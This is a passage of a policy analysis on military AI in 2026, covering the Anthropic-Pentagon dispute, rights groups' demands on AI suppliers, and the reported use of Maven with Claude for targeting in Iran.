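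Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the September ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree.

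### Who decides

When companies set limits, the Pentagon responds that elected leaders and the military run operations. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche said operational control belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

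Michael also said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to a limit. A commander would have good reason to reject that arrangement, but the California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say over operations beyond its usage policy. Michael also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation, which press reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the ban that Anthropic did not object to that use of Claude.

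Amodei also agreed that military decisions belong to the government. The disagreement is about whether a company's refusal to sell a product for a particular purpose is a military decision. With most products it isn't, because the customer can go elsewhere, as the Pentagon did when it reached a deal with OpenAI within hours. The appeals court's point about training is a better argument for the Pentagon. A supplier that keeps replacing its model can change what the model will do, and the customer may not notice. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before approving it. But Hegseth's January memo calls for new models to be in use within 30 days of public release, which leaves less time for testing and makes the military more dependent on its suppliers' latest choices.

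Anthropic's influence is therefore documented, but it was modest. Its two limits stayed in force until 2026, and Amodei wrote that, to Anthropic's knowledge, they had never held up the military's use of Claude. There is much clearer evidence of how the government changed the companies' terms. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum directed agencies to end contracts with companies that show a "repeated pattern of conduct" against its policy, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). Anthropic told the appeals court that the court's ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Other suppliers will have noticed the designation, which Anthropic says has already cost it billions of dollars in business.

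Employees had less effect than in 2018. Google and OpenAI staff signed a letter urging their employers to refuse the same demands. Unions and other groups representing workers at Amazon, Google and Microsoft published another on the day OpenAI signed.

### How the groups read the dispute

Nicole van Rooijen, executive director of Stop Killer Robots, called Anthropic's two limits "a bare minimum of responsible conduct, not cause for celebration". The coalition said that Anthropic's part in AI-enabled military systems was already cause for alarm.

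As Dorsey and colleagues point out, Anthropic's limits presumably permit mass surveillance of people outside the United States, as well as targeting software that falls short of a fully autonomous weapon. Claude was reportedly used in Iran as this kind of software, an AI decision-support system that helped to identify priority targets and choose munitions, and the limits did not cover that use. Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons would also lapse once the models became reliable enough and the military had proper safeguards, whereas the ICRC and Stop Killer Robots oppose ever letting a machine select a person to kill.

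Human Rights Watch concluded that the Pentagon was unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards by itself, and urged the governments then meeting in Geneva to strengthen the draft treaty. The ICRC also assigned responsibility for setting limits to states in the title of its October article, *AI will not set its own limits in warfare. States must* (2026). Like Hegseth, the groups don't want technology executives to decide the limits, but they want them set in international law rather than left to the American government, as he prefers.

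A treaty would change what a contract allowing "any lawful use" permits, because the phrase depends on the law in force. In a country that had joined a treaty with the ICRC's two bans, the contract would exclude the weapons they cover. It would not exclude them in the United States unless the US joined the treaty.

Dorsey and colleagues also wrote that if Anthropic gave in, momentum towards a treaty could stall and other companies might conclude that responsible design was bad for business. Anthropic did not give in, but the talks still failed in November to produce a mandate to negotiate a treaty because governments objected.

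### Hegseth's memo and human judgment

Human Rights Watch also wrote that the January memo had "apparently removed" the requirement that autonomous weapons leave commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. The memo does not remove it. The requirement is in a separate Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09, which Hegseth did not mention. The Congressional Research Service described the directive as current in April, and Senator Gallego (2026) still treated it as core Pentagon policy in June.

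The worry behind the mistake was reasonable, because Hegseth ordered officials to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with the memo. He also set up a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. Directive 3000.09 is department policy, so the board could presumably waive parts of it, although Congress must be told of any change within 30 days. On 5 June Trump told the Pentagon to rewrite the directive, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Small Wars Journal gives the deadline as 90 days.

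The existing directive is also weaker than it seems because it does not require a person to choose each target. A commander can comply by assessing the surroundings and deciding to launch a weapon, which can then select and attack targets on its own. Even without changing the directive, the Pentagon could lawfully build the kind of weapon that Anthropic would not support.

### Suppliers and the case for urgency

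Human Rights Watch argued in its June 2026 briefing that close relationships between defence ministries and technology suppliers shape how armies adopt AI. Citing a study of military procurement by Netta Goussac and Vincent Boulanin of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, it said suppliers "echo and amplify" the idea that adoption is urgent.

Human Rights Watch worries that urgency will lead armies to field AI weapons before testing them thoroughly. The law requires attackers to foresee what a weapon will do, and they can do so only if somebody has tested it thoroughly. AI is hard to test because simulations and trials reveal only part of its behaviour. If an army fields the system first and tests it in combat, its lawyers and commanders lack the information they need. Civilians lose protection as armies get used to less checking, even if no rule changes.

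Governments themselves make the argument from urgency. Hegseth wrote in January that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is how well an AI system follows its designers' intentions. Companies gain from that view of urgency and sometimes promote it. Amodei opened his statement refusing the Pentagon's demand by calling the use of AI to defend democracies existentially important, then listed what Anthropic had done for the military.

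None of this shows that suppliers changed what governments did. To "echo" an argument is to repeat one already made, and governments have their own reasons to hurry, including rivals that are buying the same technology. Human Rights Watch gives no case of a ministry shortening its tests after a supplier pressed it to, which would be better evidence. Its claim also covers only defence ministries, not lobbying at the GGE. Companies may still affect the Geneva talks by influencing a government's position at home, but the public disputes at the talks have been between states.

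### Voluntary declarations

Governments have also adopted non-binding texts on military AI. In February 2023 the Netherlands hosted the first summit on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain (REAIM), which produced a call to action. At the summit, the United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. A second REAIM summit, in Seoul in 2024, produced a "Blueprint for Action".

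Human Rights Watch credits them with raising awareness, but argues that the abstract language of "responsibility" could erase obligations that states already have and obscure where they need new rules. For example, an army that promises to verify targets as part of responsible AI may seem to be doing more than the law requires, when verification is already a legal duty.

The American declaration affirms that military AI must comply with international humanitarian law, so this criticism is too strong if it means that the texts ignore the law. Voluntary texts can also cover decision-support software and attract governments that would refuse a treaty.

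The word "responsible" is weak because almost anyone can claim it. Hegseth put his "any lawful use" order under the heading "Clarifying 'Responsible AI'" and wrote that the Pentagon must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Anthropic defended its constraints as the responsible choice.

The declarations are weak evidence of company influence, since governments adopted them. But they leave most practical questions open, and armies and their suppliers settle some of those in contracts.

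## What the groups ask of companies, and where they differ

In June 2026, 137 organisations called on technology companies to stop supplying AI for military targeting. Their objection goes beyond Anthropic's two limits because it covers software that recommends targets for a person to approve. Human Rights Watch addresses its main demand to governments, and the ICRC advises companies on the law without asking them to stop selling such software.

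### The June joint statement

The digital rights group Access Now and Amnesty International wrote the *Joint statement on AI in warfare*. According to CADE's *Rights groups call for halt to AI use in military* (2026), it came out on 15 June, the day governments began informal exchanges on military AI in Geneva. Stop Killer Robots, Article 36 and the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF) signed it, but Human Rights Watch, PAX and the ICRC did not. The 165 individual signatories include 58 people at Google or Google DeepMind and seven at OpenAI, none of whom signed on their employer's behalf.

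The statement names Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Palantir, but its demands apply to every company in the supply chain, including those that only store data. It asks them not to:

- take or carry out contracts with armies or armed groups that commit "possible violations of international law"
- sell, service or export AI decision-support systems for targeting people or for the kill chain, the military sequence that runs from finding a target to attacking it and assessing the result
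- sell or export other decision-support software, including large language models, for use in military decisions until real accountability, human control, oversight and transparency are possible

Governments should stop using AI in targeting and disclose how they use it in combat now.

Only the last of the demands on companies has an end point. The first would be the hardest to apply. Somebody alleges violations in almost every war, so a company that took "possible" literally could supply almost no army at war. The statement also does not specify who should judge the allegations.

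### The evidence from Iran and Gaza

The statement's most recent example is the war on Iran, in which US forces reportedly used Palantir's Maven Smart System with Claude built in. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that Maven puts drone video, satellite images, radar and other intelligence on a single map. Image-recognition models draw a yellow box around each possible target. An operator can select one, compare the available forces by distance, fuel and time, and order the attack from the same screen. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that with Claude added, commanders can ask, for example, for a list of missile batteries ranked by importance, and get a new list within minutes of a strike. The Brennan Center cites reports that the military also used AI to evaluate whether strikes would be legal.

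Maven is fast. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 soldiers using it matched a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in the Iraq war. CSIS writes that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as had been possible before it.

It is much less clear whether the software caused unlawful strikes, and the joint statement concedes that its precise role is unknown. On the first day of the war, an American cruise missile hit a girls' school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. US officials blamed human error, because intelligence maps still showed the building as part of a military base. But Klare cites a preliminary military assessment that mentions an AI-generated target list and inadequate human supervision. Both accounts could be true, since software that relies on an outdated map will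 repeat its errors.

Human Rights Watch cites reporting by +972 Magazine on Lavender, a system Israel used in Gaza that listed tens of thousands of suspected members of armed groups. Intelligence officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each name before a strike, often checking only that the target was male, although they knew the system made mistakes. The Israeli military said in 2024 that its systems were merely tools for analysts. The reporting relies on unnamed officers, but it describes how people reviewed the targets, and no comparable account has appeared for Iran.

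### Why the statement rejects a "human in the loop"

Armies and suppliers often answer such concerns by promising a "human in the loop", a person who must approve each strike. The signatories reply that this person can easily end up approving strikes without properly checking them. They say the software proposes targets faster than anyone can review them, and reviewers tend to accept its output because it looks objective. Reviewers also cannot see how a language model arrived at a name or a building, which makes it hard to hold anyone responsible for a mistake. The signatories object even to systems that work as intended, because they let an army attack many more targets in a day.

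Human Rights Watch also points out that attackers are legally required to take all feasible precautions, and that what is feasible depends partly on how much time they have. It argues that an army that chooses software to shorten that time should not be able to use lack of time as an excuse.

These are good reasons to distrust approval as a safeguard on its own, but they do not show that every arrangement would fail. An army could, for example, limit how many targets each officer reviews in a day or require evidence that did not come from the software. The statement does not rule this out, since it says only that technical fixes cannot solve the problem "at present".

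### What the UN Guiding Principles require

The statement bases its demands on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. They are not binding law, but governments and many large companies accept them as the standard. Under the principles, a company's duty depends on its connection to the harm:

- A company that causes harm must stop.
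- A company that contributes to harm by others must end its contribution and use its influence to reduce what remains.
- A company that is only linked to harm, through its products or customers, must use its influence to try to end it. If it has too little influence, it should consider leaving.

A firm is probably contributing to unlawful strikes if it knows of them and keeps improving the army's targeting software. If it only rents the army ordinary storage, it may just be linked to the strikes, at least until it learns what the army keeps there. In 2025 Microsoft used the kind of influence the principles describe when, according to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, it cut off an Israeli intelligence unit that had reportedly used its cloud to store intercepted Palestinian phone calls.

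The signatories doubt that companies keep much influence once they have signed a military contract. They cite Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, and reports that Google and Amazon agreed to suspend their terms of service in contracts with Israel. They conclude that a company must decide before it signs, and must refuse if it cannot prevent or reduce the risks.

This reasoning is strongest for classified work. Human Rights Watch says companies should investigate their customers more thoroughly in wartime, but a supplier cannot do this if it cannot see how an army uses its model. It also cannot tell whether it is contributing to harm or only linked to it.

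### A moratorium, a ban and pressure from investors

Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots address their main demand to states. They want an immediate moratorium on using any AI system "as the basis for targeting decisions", along with disclosure of how armies use AI now. Human Rights Watch would lift the moratorium once states had met several conditions:

- the systems do not use unreliable data or data gathered in violation of human rights
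- the speed and number of decisions stay within what users can mentally handle
- people deliberate over each use of force, so that approval is not automatic in practice
- the systems are predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable

The third condition is close to what the joint statement says is currently impossible, so the two texts disagree more about who should act than about the facts. Stop Killer Robots backs both. The moratorium is also worded more narrowly. A tool that looks for civilians near a target officers have already chosen is arguably not the "basis" of the decision, so the moratorium may not cover it, but a company that followed the joint statement could not sell it for use in a kill chain.

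WILPF wants to go further than the statement it signed. *WILPF Inputs to the UN Secretary-General's Report on Artificial Intelligence* (Acheson, 2025) opposes all military use of AI and calls prohibition "the only responsible path". Some of its reasons concern reliability, such as false output and bias. WILPF, which has opposed war since 1915, also argues that machines make wars easier to start by sparing the attacker's soldiers, while people in poorer countries bear the harm, an objection that more accurate software would not resolve.

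PAX and Privacy International also want a moratorium, and ask companies to stop supplying AI for the use of force until there are rules and effective safeguards. PAX's *When algorithms go to war* adds that companies should publish a policy saying so, and that investors should demand guarantees from the companies they own or finance. Privacy International's *Time to address the human rights implications of AI* (2026) says suppliers should disclose what kinds of personal data they process for armies, on what legal basis and under whose oversight. Investors can influence companies that ignore campaigners, but their power varies. Founders control most shareholder votes at Meta and at Alphabet, Google's parent company, so other shareholders cannot force a change there.

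### The ICRC's talks with companies

The ICRC meets technology companies to explain international humanitarian law and to discuss how they could design AI that makes compliance easier. It and the Australian and French Red Cross have also published a guide to the law for businesses, introduced in ICRC's *What private businesses need to know about international humanitarian law* (2024). The ICRC wants to ban AI in the command and control of nuclear weapons, but it does not ask companies to stop selling decision-support software. Its neutrality would also have made it hard to sign a statement that accuses Israel of genocide, which Israel denies committing.

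The ICRC also warns companies about their own safety. Technology firms and their staff are normally civilian, but a building loses its protection if an army's use of it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would give the enemy a definite advantage at that time. Employees can also lose their protection if they take a direct part in the fighting.

In March 2026 Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a third in Bahrain was also damaged. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, called the strikes the first documented case of an armed force deliberately targeting commercial data centres. Banking, payment and delivery services across the region failed, according to Fortune's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026). The Next Web's *Iran's Revolutionary Guards just named 18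 US tech firms as military targets* (2026) reported that on 31 March the Guards listed 18 American firms, including Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir, as "legitimate targets".

The legal test for a target applies to each building separately, so a list of companies is not a lawful list of targets. Just Security explains that, regardless of Amazon's contracts with the Pentagon, its data centres were lawful targets only if the buildings themselves were serving an army or about to. Nobody has shown publicly that they were, and the United States generally requires contractors to keep its military data inside the country or on its own bases. If no army was using the sites or about to, the strikes were illegal. Some military work would not make a building a lawful target. Lawfare gives the example of technology that supports an army's medical services.

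The warning may persuade executives whom the human rights argument does not, since the danger extends to their employees and civilian customers. But they could keep their military contracts and move that work to separate buildings, which would protect the bank customers in Dubai but not the people under attack.

### "Lawful by design"

Governments increasingly support the idea that developers should build compliance with the law of war into military AI. Laura Bruun and Netta Goussac, of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, accept that design matters. A developer chooses the training data, for instance, and sets how confident the software must be before it labels something a target. With a lower threshold, the software will find more real targets but also label more civilian objects as targets.

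Bruun and Goussac (2026), in *Collaboration without over-reliance*, warn that governments may trust their suppliers too much. Their first reason is that few suppliers seem to have expertise in international humanitarian law. The websites and job advertisements of Anduril, Palantir, Helsing, Anthropic and others barely mention it, but this is thin evidence because a firm can employ lawyers without advertising them. Their second reason is more convincing. The lawfulness of an attack also depends on where and how an army uses the system, and on who operates it. An attack with a well-designed system can still be unlawful if untrained staff use it in a place its makers never planned for. Finally, the law binds mainly states, which remain responsible whatever a supplier has promised.

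Bruun and Goussac want governments to test suppliers' claims independently and to write contracts that require firms to disclose legally relevant information. This advice is compatible with the ICRC's talks with companies, but it weakens the case of any supplier that offers built-in safeguards as a substitute for the army's own checks.

### OpenAI's reply

On 5 May 2026, Amnesty International asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their human rights policies for military work. Anthropic had not answered when Amnesty's *Global* (2026) was published with OpenAI's response. There, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the use of AI in conflict is "increasingly unavoidable", so the question is how to limit the harm. It said the Pentagon may not use its technology to carry out mass domestic surveillance, direct autonomous weapons, or automate high-stakes decisions. It added that technical guardrails and its own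 embedded staff would back up the contract.

The contract is weaker than the letter suggests. Under the wording OpenAI published, the Pentagon may not use the system to direct autonomous weapons independently where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", a condition the letter omits. Since Pentagon policy does not require a person to choose each target, the clause may rule out very little.

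The joint statement mainly opposes software that recommends targets to an officer, and none of the three limits prevents this. In its principles for national security work, OpenAI says that targeting uses are "not categorically disallowed" but need closer scrutiny. It agrees with the signatories that human judgment must be "meaningful in practice, not merely formal". But it sets no measurable standard, such as a minimum review time, and it accepts that it may have limited visibility in highly sensitive settings. In those settings it would have trouble finding out whether officers were really exercising judgment.

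### Whether the software can protect civilians

The ICRC's position poses a harder problem for the joint statement. The ICRC says that decision-support systems, if used carefully, can make civilians safer, for example by recommending the weapon and method of attack likely to do the least incidental harm. A complete halt would give up that benefit. In Minab, a tool that searched public sources for signs of civilian life might have found the school.

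The ICRC qualifies this view, noting that the tools need good data and cannot fix an unlawful targeting policy, which they would only carry out faster and on a larger scale. Much depends on whether an army uses the time it saves to check each target more carefully or to attack more targets. CSIS says that Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour, but its supporting figures cover output and staffing, not civilian casualties. The strike totals from Iran suggest that US forces used much of the extra capacity to attack more targets. The record so far therefore supports a halt to tools that generate targets more strongly than a halt to tools that help protect civilians, but the joint statement does not distinguish between them.

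### When another supplier steps in

When companies have refused military work, the Pentagon has found other suppliers. Palantir took over work on Maven after Google left, and CSIS reports that SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have agreed to provide AI on classified networks since the Pentagon's break with Anthropic.

A company's refusal can still cause delay. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Anthropic, said that the department had relied on a single AI supplier and could not easily switch to other models, because connecting one to classified systems takes a lot of work. He also said that the department would never again depend on one model, so future refusals should cause less delay.

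A joint refusal would be harder to get around than one company's. On 27 February, Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026) reported that Altman had promised staff the same limits as Anthropic, and added that replacing Claude could become far more complicated if other leading firms took the same position. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal that day.

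The Guiding Principles hold each company responsible for its own part in the harm, even if a competitor would have taken the contract. That rule guides a company's conduct, but it makes no one safer if the replacement is just as capable and less careful. The argument that a competitor would step in is much weaker against the moratorium, because a government that adopted one would stop using such systems whoever supplied them. The Pentagon is moving in the opposite direction, with $2.3 billion for Maven and a related battle-management system in its 2027 budget request.
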